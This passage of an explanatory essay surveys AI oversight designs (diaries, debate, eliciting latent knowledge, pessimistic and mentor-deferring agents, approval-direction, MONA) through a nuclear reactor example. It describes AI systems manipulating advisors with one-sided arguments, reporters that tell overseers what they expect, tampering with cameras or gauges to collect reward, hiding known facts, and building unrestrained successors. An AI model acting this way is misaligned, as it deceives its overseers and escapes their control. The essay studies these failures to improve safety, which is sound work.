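Shah then raised the example of the gadget that the advisor doesn't recognise as a self-replicating nanorobot. An AI that has learned to maximise paperclips builds the nanorobot, which will turn atoms into paperclips without further instructions. He did not see how DRL would help. Kosoy replied that the advisor won't do anything complicated that they don't understand. That restriction would rule out most ambitious projects, so she introduced the diary to relax it. The AI may carry out a complicated plan if it first writes an explanation that the advisor can understand and finds convincing.

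Shah also asked whether DRL provides any safety beyond what people would get by reviewing every action of the AI, or whether it only reduces the work of reviewing. Kosoy said the current version was more or less a conservative form of review that takes less work. In theory it takes much less, because her bound on delegations grows far more slowly than the number of actions to review. She hoped the softer version would go further and have the AI act as the advisor would on their "best day".

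Kosoy's most important concession in the exchange was that the AI could still manipulate the advisor. The AI can write only explanations that the advisor could have produced, which gives some protection. But Kosoy considered this insufficient, because the AI could include every argument for its plan that the advisor might think of and leave out every argument against it.

Suppose there are ten arguments for building the reactor and ten against, all sound and independent, and each shifts the odds by a factor of two. Someone who starts at even odds and hears all twenty will end at even odds. If they hear only the ten in favour, they will end at odds of 2¹⁰ to 1, or 1,024 to 1, and be 99.9 percent sure that the plan is good, even though every argument they heard was sound.

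DRL's safety test doesn't detect this. If the advisor, working alone, picked ten of the twenty arguments at random to write down, the chance of picking all ten favourable ones would be 1 in 184,756. That is greater than zero, so the one-sided diary passes. A limit on how far the AI may depart from the advisor's behaviour would not be much stricter. Always choosing the ten favourable arguments produces about 17.5 bits of divergence, a fifth of what the 20-step reactor project produced.

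An advisor who knows that the AI selected the arguments in its diary can avoid being fooled by discounting them, but then learns nothing from the diary. If the AI could find ten favourable arguments for any plan, good or bad, reading ten of them is no evidence either way, and the odds that the plan is good should stay even.

### Debate

Kosoy told Shah that she had a research direction for using debate to strengthen the diary. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei had proposed debate in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge, and each receives a reward for winning. In the example above, the second AI would have an incentive to produce the ten missing arguments, which would make the odds even again.

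Debate could also help a judge who can't follow the whole subject, because the debaters narrow their disagreement to one small step that the judge can check. Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, to show that this lets a weak judge settle claims about computations far beyond what the judge could perform alone.

The method can fail when neither debater can find the faulty step. For example, a debater might claim that a very large number is prime and break the claim into parts: the number has no divisor in this range, none in the next range, and so on. The opponent can quickly test the number and find that it is not prime, so one of the parts must be false. But the opponent would have to factor the number to show which part is false, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. A reactor's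 safety case with a thousand claims could hide one false claim in the same way, and a judge who checks one claim at random would have a 0.1 percent chance of finding it.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) changes the rules of debate to deal with obfuscation. One debater breaks the problem into parts, and the other only has to estimate how probable each part is. The estimates can be wrong as long as the first debater can't feasibly tell them apart from the truth. Against a simple kind of obfuscation with q parts, a second round of the same trick leaves the estimate off by at most 1/q², or 1 percent for ten parts. This mathematical result assumes idealised debaters and doesn't show how well real people judge.

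Experiments on judges have given mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, a difference unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.028). Accuracy on related subtopics also rose, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, which the paper describes as a transfer of the benefit, but with a p-value of 1.0 the rise is no statistical evidence of one. Judges who were very confident after a debate were more often right, which could help an advisor decide when to trust their own verdict. When weaker language models acted as judges, the effect of debate ranged from significant improvement to a loss of accuracy. Even after a debate, the human judges were wrong about four times in ten, which is too often to rely on for a decision like starting a reactor.

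Honest debaters can also mislead. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) distinguishes honesty about the claim under discussion from the safety of the whole interaction. Language models can change someone's beliefs without stating anything false, because framing affects how people interpret true evidence. A debate might correctly settle whether a valve can withstand a certain pressure and still leave the advisor wrongly believing that the valve is the main risk. Debate is therefore a promising remedy for one-sided arguments and has good theory behind it, but it is not yet a dependable way for a layperson to approve a dangerous project.

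### Three conditions on a plan

A written plan protects the advisor only if it is faithful, complete and judgeable. It is faithful if it describes what the AI will actually do and why. It is complete if it states every effect that would change the advisor's decision. It is judgeable if the advisor can tell from reading it whether it is a good plan.

Suppose the AI writes a clear plan for a reactor with two independent sets of cooling pumps. The plan lists everything the reactor would do to the people and land around it, and the advisor can judge it well. The AI then installs only one set because that is cheaper. The plan was complete and judgeable for the reactor it described, but it was not faithful, because the AI built a different one.

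In another case, the plan is faithful and judgeable in what it covers, but incomplete. The AI builds exactly what it described, and the advisor understands every step, but the plan does not mention that the fuel needs cooling for months after a shutdown. The advisor would have refused if they had known they might one day have to provide that cooling alone.

Suppose the AI writes a complete four-thousand-page plan, including the size of every cooling pump, and follows it exactly. If the advisor can't tell this plan from an otherwise identical one whose main pump is too small, their approval is still no evidence that the plan is good. For example, if half of all plans are bad and the advisor approves 90% of good and bad plans alike, half of the approved plans are bad. That share falls to 10% if the advisor approves 90% of good plans but only 10% of bad ones.

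Kosoy's diary supports some of these conditions more than others. It encourages a plan the advisor can judge, because the AI has to explain itself in terms the advisor might use. It also gives some support to faithfulness. An advisor who has written a plan for a water tank would not then load uranium into it, so an AI that has written the same entry can't either. But the AI can still take any step that suits both the water tank and the reactor. The diary doesn't support completeness, as Kosoy's concession about one-sided arguments shows.

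### The diamond in the vault

The hardest part of faithfulness is that an AI trained by people may learn to tell them what they would believe anyway. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written at the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain this problem with a thought experiment about a diamond in a vault.

The SmartVault is a building full of sensors and machinery that can stop burglars. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the machinery, so an AI does it. The AI contains a predictor, a model that predicts what the camera will show next from the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions. People rate the predicted footage, and the AI searches for actions that lead to footage they rate highly.

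People can follow some of these action sequences, but others are far too complicated. One sequence might catch the thief, while another might let the thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted footage looks equally good in both cases. The owner could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on that, since a capable enough AI might find a plan that fools every camera.

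"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" suggests asking the AI. To predict that the camera will show a diamond after the theft, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. The engineers add a reporter, a second output that uses the same calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. They train it on simple cases where people are sure of the right answer, and hope it will also answer truthfully in cases people can't follow.

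Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. The direct translator converts what the predictor represents into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator looks up where the diamond is and reports whether that point is inside the vault, in a robber's bag or in another country. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage and the list of actions, and reports that conclusion. The two reporters give the same answers as long as people judge the training cases correctly. They differ only when the footage would deceive a person, in which case the human simulator gives the person's wrong answer.

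Mistakes in the training answers make this problem worse. Suppose people label a thousand cases and get ten wrong. The direct translator matches 990 of their answers and the human simulator matches all thousand, so training favours the simulator. Christiano and colleagues set these mistakes aside for most of their report, because the problem exists even if people never make any.

In the reactor example, the advisor asks whether water covers the core. A direct translator would answer from the AI's own model of the core. A human simulator would give the answer the advisor would infer from the gauges, so the advisor would learn nothing new, and if a stuck gauge misled them, the simulator's answer would be wrong too.

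The vault problem applies to Kosoy's diary. Her AI writes what the advisor might write, much as a human simulator would. The rule allows true entries, since the advisor might write those too. But when a true entry and a comforting false one are both allowed, the AI chooses the one that leads to more reward, and it gets more reward if the advisor approves the reactor than if they stop it.

### Where the research stands in 2026

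In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped that within a year they would either make significant progress towards a solution or understand clearly why the problem is hard. They tried to break every proposal, including the many submitted when the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes. ARC's *ELK prize results* describes one idea for spotting a human simulator, which is to reward reporters whose answers are hard to predict, or whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. ARC found a reporter that defeats this idea by using the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possible worlds that fit the footage. Its answers vary a great deal but are no closer to the truth.

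*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) reports experiments that search a language model's internal activity for patterns that indicate the truth even when the model's output is misleading. A simple classifier called a probe reads these patterns and turns them into an answer people can understand.

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three families of models to use knowledge while denying that they had it. One model replied as if it knew that the user was a woman, but denied knowing this when asked. The researchers then tried several ways of helping a second AI guess the secret. The most effective was to write the opening words of the model's reply and let it continue, which often revealed the secret. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew the secrets and could state them in a few words.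 In the vault, nobody knows the answer in advance, and the relevant fact may not correspond to any idea that people have.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) returns to the distinction between the direct translator and the human simulator. During training, the model learns to respond to evaluators of different quality, from weak to stronger oversight. After training, engineers ask it to respond as it would to an ideal evaluator. The method could draw out knowledge that ordinary training suppresses. But no ideal evaluator took part in the training, so the model has to extrapolate and might give the answer a slightly sharper human would believe.

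The Alignment Research Center (ARC) itself has moved towards more basic questions. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one of its researchers, speaking only for himself, describes a plan to calculate from a model's structure how often it would behave catastrophically, without waiting for examples. The part of the plan closest to the vault is an optional tool for checking whether an output looks good for the right reasons, which would distinguish footage of a real diamond from footage of a picture. He writes that nobody has managed to turn this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that it is mostly "on the back burner". He also considers the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good a real technical problem, and calls that part of the agenda the most neglected. ARC won't be able to test methods for it for years.

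Researchers in 2026 can therefore often extract a hidden fact from a model when they know what kind of fact to look for, but they have no method that guarantees a faithful report about a project the human reader can't check.

### A transparent AI with other aims

An AI would not deserve trust with everything even if it truthfully disclosed all its beliefs and aims. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about when a human should let an AI decide. The paper calls this delegation, although a DRL agent delegates in the opposite direction, to its advisor.

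In the model, the human and the AI each assign probabilities to events and choose whatever has the highest expected utility. The human is unsure what the AI believes and wants. Each combination of beliefs and aims the AI might have is a profile. Blanket trust means that, for every possible set of options, the human expects to do at least as well by letting the AI choose as by personally picking any option.

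The theorem states that blanket trust is rational if and only if the AI agrees with the human in a demanding sense. For every profile the AI might have, it must prefer one action to another whenever a human who learned that it had this profile would. It follows that whenever the AI considers one event more likely than another, a human who has learned the profile must consider it at least as likely. The proof assumes that the AI is certain of its own beliefs and aims, and that the available actions are varied enough to combine with one another.

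The proof shows that one possible disagreement is enough to rule out blanket trust. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the AI cares too much about electricity output and would choose a thin safety margin for the reactor when the human would choose a thick one. The thick margin is worth 50 units more to the human. We can then construct two options that are identical unless the AI has this profile, in which case one gives the thin margin and the other gives the thick one. An AI with this profile would choose the thin margin, so by leaving the choice to the AI instead of picking the thick margin, the human loses 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 units on average. The same argument works for any positive probability and any positive loss.

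The theorem holds even if the AI knows far more than the human, as long as the human would come to agree with the AI after learning what it believes and wants. If they would still disagree after full disclosure, transparency only lets the human see the disagreement and refuse; it can't resolve it.

Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that real people and neural networks don't consistently maximise expected utility, but they argue that the difficulty can only grow when an AI is opaque and less rational than their idealised one. A more important limit is that the result covers every possible decision, including contrived ones like the choice between safety margins. Trust in a narrower range of decisions is possible even with a lot of disagreement.

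Their example is a bet on rain that costs x if the day stays dry and pays 1 − x if it rains. The human considers rain as likely as not. The AI puts the chance at either 60 or 40 percent, but the human thinks these estimates are far too cautious and that rain is certain when the AI gives 60 percent and impossible when it gives 40. Whatever x is, letting the AI decide is never worse for the human than deciding without its estimate. At x = 0.5, letting the AI decide gains the human 0.25 on average, while deciding without the estimate gains nothing. The human still disagrees with the AI about some bets. At x = 0.9, the AI refuses even when its estimate is 60 percent, while a human who knew that estimate would accept because they would consider rain certain.

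Herrmann and colleagues' second example, about an AI with different aims, supports their conclusion only if the fee is lower than the one they use. Alice can open a box that contains −400, 25, 100 or 225 dollars with equal probability. The average is −12.50 dollars, so she would leave it shut. Bob, who dislikes risk more than she does, can rule out one of the wrong amounts before he decides whether to open it, and he charges her 50 dollars. They conclude that Alice should let him choose. But in their own list of outcomes, where she pays the fee only when Bob opens the box, she loses about 2 dollars on average, against zero for leaving it shut. With a fee of 40 dollars she would gain about 3 dollars on average, so a misaligned expert can be worth hiring if the fee is low enough.

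A written plan narrows the advisor's decision in the same way, because they approve one project rather than everything the AI might ever do. The theorem doesn't count against that, but it does count against an advisor who reads ten good plans and then lets the AI carry out the eleventh unread because it has always been open with them.

A reactor, however, requires new decisions for as long as it runs. Herrmann and colleagues call the options available to an agent its "reach", and they point out that an AI with greater reach encounters situations the human would never have faced. Even a human who would trust the AI with any given decision may be right to turn it down if its reach would lead it to face worse decisions than the human would have faced. This is close to Taylor's objection in decision-theoretic terms. Approving the construction of a reactor also commits someone to making every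 later choice about its pumps, fuel and alarms, so a complete plan would have to describe those choices, including the ones the advisor will face alone if the AI delegates.

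## Agents that stay close to what a human mentor has done

A complete plan for a reactor would have to cover every later decision, including ones nobody has foreseen. Another family of designs works without such a plan. The AI compares its situation with what has happened before. If the situation is new, the AI either avoids it or hands control to a human mentor.

To see how these designs differ, suppose an AI has to supply a town with electricity, and its mentors are engineers who have built many gas-fired power stations but no reactors. A new type of reactor would supply the town best. Like a gas-fired station, it would contain pipes, pumps and turbines, so most of the work would look familiar to the mentors.

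An evaluation of each design should establish whether the AI would start the reactor before any mentor had started one, and what would happen to the coolant pumps a day after the reactor shuts down. At a gas-fired power station, the mentors turn the pumps off a day after the burners go out, without harm. A reactor still produces decay heat at that point, so copying the mentors could melt the core.

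### Asking for help in unfamiliar states

Plaut and colleagues describe each state by n numbers, such as sensor readings, and treat two states as similar if the straight-line distance between them is small. At each step, their agent does the following.

1. A learning algorithm predicts what the mentor would do in the current state.
2. The agent looks up the earlier states in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that same action, and finds the nearest one.
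3. If the nearest one is further away than a threshold ε, the agent asks for help, performs the mentor's action and records it.
4. Otherwise, it performs the predicted action alone. It still asks now and then at random, to keep improving its predictions.

The agent never sees a reward. Plaut and colleagues reason that in the real world nobody observes the true probability of a catastrophe, only whether one occurred.

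Their main assumption is called local generalisation. Let μ(s, a) be the probability of avoiding catastrophe when the agent takes action a in state s. For any two states s and s′,

|μ(s, mentor's action in s) − μ(s, mentor's action in s′)| ≤ L × distance(s, s′)

Applying a lesson from state s′ in state s reduces safety only slightly if the two states are close, and the constant L limits how fast that reduction can grow with the distance between them. Plaut and colleagues note that avoiding catastrophe is impossible without some assumption like this.

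For a task of T steps, they set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)). The agent's total regret and its number of requests for help then grow roughly like T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is slower than T, so both become negligible per step over a long enough task. The proof also assumes that the agent knows the set of policies the mentor might be following, and that this set is not too varied.

The theorem requires very little skill of the mentor because it compares the agent only with the mentor. An agent that melts the core has zero regret if the mentor would have melted it too.

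This agent would not start building the town's first reactor, because it copies its mentors, who build gas stations. The danger arises if somebody puts it in charge of an existing reactor. Whether it then asks about the pumps depends on how its designers measure the distance between its actions and what a mentor has done.

Suppose the agent has two sensors, for water temperature and pressure, each scaled from 0 to 1. They read 0.300 and 0.100 at a gas-fired power station a day after the burners go out, and 0.306 and 0.108 at a nuclear reactor a day after shutdown, so the two states are 0.010 apart. The mentors have turned the pumps off in the first state, and the agent predicts that they would do the same in the second. The table shows what the agent does under five choices of sensors, scale and task length. It assumes a 1,000-megawatt reactor whose decay heat falls from 70 megawatts just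 after shutdown to 10 megawatts a day later.

| Sensors | Planned steps | Threshold ε | Distance | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature and pressure | 100,000 | 0.022 | 0.010 | Turns the pumps off |
| Temperature and pressure | 10 million | 0.005 | 0.010 | Asks |
| Also decay heat, as a share of full power | 100,000 | 0.056 | 0.014 | Turns the pumps off |
| Also decay heat, as a share of its own maximum | 100,000 | 0.056 | 0.143 | Asks |
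| As in the row above, plus three sensors that read the same in both states | 100,000 | 0.193 | 0.143 | Turns the pumps off |

The physical danger is the same in every row. A longer planned task lowers the threshold, so the agent becomes more careful. A decay-heat sensor helps only if its scale is fine enough for 10 megawatts to count as a large difference. Adding irrelevant sensors makes the agent less careful because they enlarge the space of possible states, and without a higher threshold the agent would need too many requests to cover that space.

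The constant L doesn't help the agent here, because the agent isn't given its value and behaves the same way whatever it is. L appears only in the guarantee, where it multiplies the regret. If turning off the reactor's pumps leaves a 20 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe and leaving them on is safe, local generalisation holds in the first row only if L is at least 0.8/0.010 = 80. In the fourth row, 5.6 is enough.

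The number of sensors also determines how long the agent must run before the guarantee is useful. With n sensors, the bound on how much more often the agent causes catastrophe than the mentor shrinks like T^(−1/(2n+2)) over T steps. With two sensors, this factor falls to 0.1 after a million steps, but with twenty sensors it takes 10⁴² steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are barely better than T when n is large, and suggest that starting with a stock of recorded examples could improve them a lot.

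They consider states that look close but differ in danger, such as a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray. If the risk of cancer jumped at 3 mm, encoding size as a plain number would break the assumption, but they answer that a better encoding would place the two spots far apart. They add that the agent doesn't need the encoding itself, only a way to find the distance to the nearest familiar state. But their proof requires those distances to be exact, which they compare to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, a major open problem.

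This answer is mathematically correct, but it moves the hard part of the problem into the encoding. To place the reactor far from the gas station, somebody has to know that decay heat matters and how much of it is dangerous, which the gas engineers don't know.

Asking them doesn't help much either. In the second and fourth rows, the agent asks a mentor, who turns the pumps off. The agent then records that as the right action for every state within ε of the reactor's state.

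### The pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) had already described an agent that avoids novelty without measuring distance. The agent considers many world-models, each a full hypothesis about how observations and rewards depend on everything that has happened so far. It updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule, then chooses an action in three steps.

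1. It takes the most probable world-models, in order, until together they hold more than a fraction β of the total probability.
2. It finds the policy with the best worst case, meaning the highest expected reward in whichever of those world-models is least favourable to it.
3. It draws a world-model and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates what the mentor would earn. If this beats its own worst case by more than a random margin, or if its own worst case is zero, the mentor acts instead.

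Suppose the agent is choosing between a gas station and a reactor, and has three world-models left.

| World-model | Probability | Reward per step, gas station | Reward per step, reactor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0 from start-up onwards |

An ordinary agent averages over all three, expects 0.873 from the reactor and builds it. With β = 0.95, the pessimistic agent considers only A and B, which together hold 0.99 of the probability. The reactor's worst case is then 0.7, so this agent builds it too. With β = 0.995, it also has to consider C, so the reactor's worst case drops to zero and the agent chooses the gas station.

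The safety theorem generalises world-model C. For any event E that has never happened, there is a world-model that matches the true world until E occurs and pays nothing afterwards. Past observations can't count against it, since it has predicted them all as well as the truth has. As long as it is among the world-models the agent considers, causing E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore does something else, or defers if nothing else is better. If w is the probability that the agent gave this world-model at the start, then

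Probability that the agent is never the first to cause E ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/w

If w is one in a million and the designers want to be 99 percent sure, 1 − β has to be 10⁻⁸. The agent then has to take seriously almost every hypothesis it can think of.

A program of limited complexity must be able, in principle, to detect E from the history, but nobody needs to describe E to the agent or recognise it when it happens. This covers a case where DRL fails, the 20-step project in which every step looks harmless. "A reactor of this type starts up" is a simple event, so the agent avoids causing it however many familiar steps lead there.

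Cohen and Hutter assume very little about the mentor. For the agent to avoid a particular catastrophe, the mentor must not cause it either. If the agent's hypotheses include the mentor's true policy, the agent's expected reward eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's. Cohen and Hutter chose not to rely on a mentor who watches for danger and steps in, because a mentor "may not recognize action sequences which lead to critical failure". The same mentor might still be trusted never to carry out such a sequence alone, because it is too complicated. This is close to Taylor's point about the reactor, and it explains why the agent itself has to refuse such actions.

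The protection covers only the agent's own actions. If a mentor starts the reactor, everything the agent can do next is unprecedented, because no one has acted beside a running reactor of this type. If the agent is pessimistic enough to avoid unprecedented actions, every option has a worst case of zero, and the gas engineer has to decide.

### Golden Handcuffs

The agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* behaves similarly under a simpler rule. Its true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its designers give it a prior that allows rewards as low as −L. Once it regularly receives high rewards, trying something new could, by its own estimate, raise them only slightly but lower them a great deal.

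In the example above, world-model C would now assign −L after start-up instead of 0. With L = 10, the reactor is worth 0.873 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.773, and the agent still prefers it to the gas station. With L = 99, the reactor is worth about −0.12, and the agent chooses the gas station. It doesn't consult a mentor because it has a good alternative.

Two events put a mentor in control:

- If even the best available policy has an expected value of −1 or less, a mentor takes the next step. This is certain to happen once the agent gives a probability of 2/(L + 1) or more to −L rewards from now on, whatever it does. For L = 999, that is 0.2 percent.
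- At random moments, a mentor takes over for a longer stretch so that the agent can learn from good strategies it would not have tried. These moments become rarer over time, but each stretch gets longer.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* proves that its agent, which can have several mentors, eventually does at least as well as the best of them almost all the time. Over T steps, the number of steps at which the agent falls noticeably short grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3). Cohen and Hutter's result covered a single mentor and gave no such rate.

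The mentors' share of the work slowly approaches zero. At step t, a mentor takes over at random with probability t^(−1/3) and stays in control for ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps, where γ is the discount factor. For an agent that looks about a hundred steps ahead, mentors are in control roughly 70 percent of the time around the millionth step, about 26 percent around the billionth, and about 4 percent around the trillionth.

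As in Cohen and Hutter's result, the agent is compared with a mentor who starts from the agent's current situation. An agent that has already melted a reactor core can still do as well as the mentor from that point, because the mentor couldn't undo the damage either. The comparison therefore doesn't establish safety, which depends on a separate theorem.

That theorem concerns simple events. The agent either follows its optimizing policy, which pursues reward, or hands over to a mentor. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises an event E from the history. If L is at least 2^(K + C), where C is a fixed constant that the paper doesn't calculate, the optimizing policy never causes E until a mentor has. Each extra bit in E's description doubles the L required. A catastrophe that takes 200 more bits to describe than "the reactor starts" would require an L about 10⁶⁰ times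 larger.

One precedent from a mentor doesn't necessarily allow the agent to do the same thing. The agent can be responsible for the nth occurrence of E only if n × (log₂(n + 1))² exceeds L/2^(K + C). If L is a hundred times the minimum, that first becomes possible at the tenth occurrence, so if E is starting a reactor, a mentor would have to start nine before the agent could start one.

The paper also derives a result close to the principle "Don't do anything I mightn't do". If a short program can describe the mentors, the agent takes only actions that some mentor might take. Mentors that are trusted software might meet this condition. But a program that describes everything an experienced engineer would and would not do is likely to be enormous, and L would have to be exponentially larger.

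In theory, the mentors need to know only one safe action and don't have to recognise every dangerous one. Once a simple catastrophic event has happened for the first time, the agent immediately hands control to the mentor, who can take any precaution, including shutting the agent down. But this means the mentor takes over when something new has happened. If a pump fails for the first time in a running reactor, the gas engineer takes control when a reactor specialist is most needed, and switching off the AI won't cool the core.

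*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* raises this difficulty in general terms. Its guarantee depends on mentors never causing the bad event, and the paper calls for research into how feasible that is when each mentor "inherits the past actions of other policies". It also warns that the agent might build a successor without handcuffs, and that a mentor who later overrides the original agent may be unable to stop the successor. A reactor is not an agent, but it resembles such a successor in that it goes on producing heat after the mentor has taken over from the AI that built it.

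### Measuring the AI against its user's expectations

Kosoy's later design, in which the human forecasts their own success and failure, rests on the Hippocratic principle, which she proposed in March 2021 and named after the doctor's duty to do no harm. Under this principle, an AI should not make things worse than if its user had carried on alone, judged by the user's own beliefs and averaged over the outcomes they consider possible. If a user has such an AI, then according to those beliefs, running it is at least as good as continuing to look for a better one.

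She calls the algorithm Hippocratic timeline-driven learning, where the "timeline" is the user's forecast. The AI and the user take turns using a shared output, such as a keyboard.

At first the AI mostly watches. It learns to predict what the user tends to do and how the user's forecast changes afterwards. If the forecast usually improves after a certain action, the AI learns that the user should take that action more often. It may eventually predict the user's later satisfaction or regret better than the user can.

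When the AI takes over, it picks the most promising of a few samples of what the user might do in the next hour, which is a form of quantilization. This limits how far the AI can stray, because with k samples, no course of action becomes more than k times as likely as it was for the user alone.

A larger k makes the samples more likely to include a very good approach, but it could also increase the risk of a fatal mistake. Suppose the user has a 10 percent chance of hitting on a very good approach in the next hour. Five samples include it 41 percent of the time, and twenty include it 88 percent of the time. But a 1 percent risk of a fatal mistake could rise to 5 percent with five samples and 18 percent with twenty.

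The gas engineer would almost never design and start a reactor within an hour, so the samples would almost never include this. But the limit applies to each hour separately. Suppose the engineer has a 5 percent chance of taking the next useful step towards a reactor in any hour. At least one of five samples would then include that step 23 percent of the time. An AI that chose the step whenever it appeared would take an average of a little over four hours per step and finish a 20-step project in about 88 hours.

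The forecast is supposed to prevent this kind of drift. Each hour begins with the user's latest estimate of the chances of success and failure, so a reactor that alarms the user gets a lower score. But a gas engineer who sees no danger in a shut-down reactor will report good prospects, and the AI may then turn off the pumps without violating the Hippocratic principle.

The table sets the four designs side by side.

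| Design | What it needs from the human | Would it start the first reactor? | The pumps a day after shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for help | Choices that remain safe in nearby states | No, it copies its mentors | Turns them off or asks, depending on the distance measure |
| Pessimistic agent | Never causes the catastrophe | No, if β is high enough | Won't be the first to turn them off, but may hand over to a mentor who does |
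| Golden Handcuffs | Never causes the catastrophe | No, if L is high enough | Same as the pessimistic agent |
| Hippocratic learning | Accurate forecasts of their own success and failure | Only in stages that the user might take and thinks are going well | Follows the user's forecast |

The pessimistic and Golden Handcuffs agents do better on the pumps because they consider the whole history. That history includes the plant running as a reactor yesterday, so turning off the pumps of a recently used reactor is a new event even if the temperature and pressure look ordinary. An agent that compares only current readings misses this unless its designers add the reactor's past to the readings.

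### Is the agent safe only because it is timid?

People hope that advanced AI will do things that no human has managed, and these designs achieve safety largely by preventing such things. Harmless innovations, such as a new kind of turbine, are as unprecedented as disasters, so making the agent more cautious blocks more of both. Raising L about a thousandfold extends the guarantee to events with descriptions ten bits longer, and there can be roughly a thousand times as many of those.

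Cohen and Hutter reply that an agent can stay within precedent without simply imitating its mentor. In their example, a mentor tosses a fair coin to pick heads or tails. Heads earns 1 and tails earns ½, so the mentor averages ¾. The pessimistic agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, however high β is. They had wondered whether extreme pessimism would make the agent indistinguishable from the mentor, but proved that an outside observer could eventually tell them apart. An agent supervised by the gas engineers could likewise run a gas station better than any of them by combining their best habits.

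That reply is limited because the agent improves only on choices its mentor already makes. The theorem shows that the agent can outdo the coin-tosser, but not that it could ever provide the town with a reactor.

Another reply is that bolder agents are worse. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that are guaranteed to end up acting optimally in every computable environment. This guarantee requires an agent to keep trying everything. The paper proves that, for an agent with the strong form of the guarantee, any given event will eventually either happen or become permanently impossible for the agent to cause. The proof assumes that the environment never offers the agent near-perfect rewards forever. Under that assumption, the agent eventually is either destroyed or becomes too restricted to destroy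 itself, and it eventually causes a meltdown if it remains able to cause one.

The same paper proposes an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor and asks the mentor to explore more often when it expects to learn more. In a small simulated environment with irreversible mistakes, Mentee outperformed both its weak mentor and the agents that explore everything. This shows that a cautious agent can surpass its mentor, but the environment was far simpler than a building site.

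*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* acknowledges that its agent doesn't distinguish good novelty from bad and can't achieve outcomes that require superhuman performance beyond the mentors' abilities. The paper suggests using more capable or adventurous mentors, possibly trusted AI systems, if formal verification can establish that they are safe. It also says experiments will have to show whether any value of L is both safe enough and useful enough for real tasks.

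Those experiments will have to use approximations. The Golden Handcuffs agent is uncomputable as defined, Cohen and Hutter give no practical algorithm for a powerful pessimistic agent, and Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use. The theorems describe ideal agents, and nobody has yet shown that a trained neural network would be as cautious.

Following the suggestion to use bolder mentors would mean hiring nuclear engineers for the town's reactor. If they had built and run many reactors of this type, the agent would have a precedent for starting one, and their answers about the pumps would be useful. The agent could then learn to do the job at least as well as they do, while asking for help less and less. But people would have had to build the first reactors of that type without the AI.

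## Training an AI only on steps its overseer approves

An AI that only does what humans have done before can't build the town's first reactor. In 2014, Paul Christiano proposed a more permissive rule: an AI may do something new if a person, usually called the overseer, would judge it a good idea. A team at Google DeepMind turned a version of this rule into a training method in 2025 and tested it on language models.

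### Approval in place of goals

Christiano's proposal was a response to the growing number of machines that pursue goals. If such machines become as smart as people, he warned in Arbital's *Approval directed agents* (Arbital was a website for explanatory essays), their goals may shape the future as much as ours do. His alternative, defined in Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, is an agent that always picks the action a with the highest value of

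V(a) = how good the human operator would consider action a, upon reflection

The operator only has to judge possible actions, not specify what a good future looks like. But the formula is incomplete until somebody defines "upon reflection". An operator might approve a reactor design after thinking about it for an hour but reject it after studying reactor physics for a year.

The overseer can also go wrong by having less information about an action than the AI that chose it. Christiano called this the informed oversight problem. In his original example, an overseer wants to train an AI to make original art. If the AI copies an obscure painting, it has information showing that the work is a copy, but an overseer who has never seen the painting may reward the AI for originality.

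Arbital's *Informed oversight* states the problem formally. Agent A produces an action y, and overseer B, whose real aim is U, gives it a reward B(y). If B(y) is as good an estimate of U(y) as anyone could make with A's information, then A serves B's aim by maximising its reward. This condition can fail even if B is smarter than A, because B may lack a relevant fact that A knows.

*Informed oversight* discusses one suggested remedy, which is to show the overseer the agent's thought process as well as its action. This works only if the overseer understands how the agent thinks. Another remedy is to reward the agent for an informative explanation on top of the overseer's rating. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that this fails when a good explanation would lower the rating. Suppose a full explanation earns a bonus of 0.5, and the overseer rates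 a reactor design 0.9 if they don't know about its undersized pump and 0.2 if they do. The agent earns 0.9 by not mentioning the pump and 0.7 by explaining it.

### How MONA assigns credit

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses a narrower problem, multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want if they understood it. A chatbot that flatters its users does this in a single step. Multi-step reward hacking takes at least two steps, none of which is enough alone, as when an AI tampers with a gauge and later collects a reward for a good reading.

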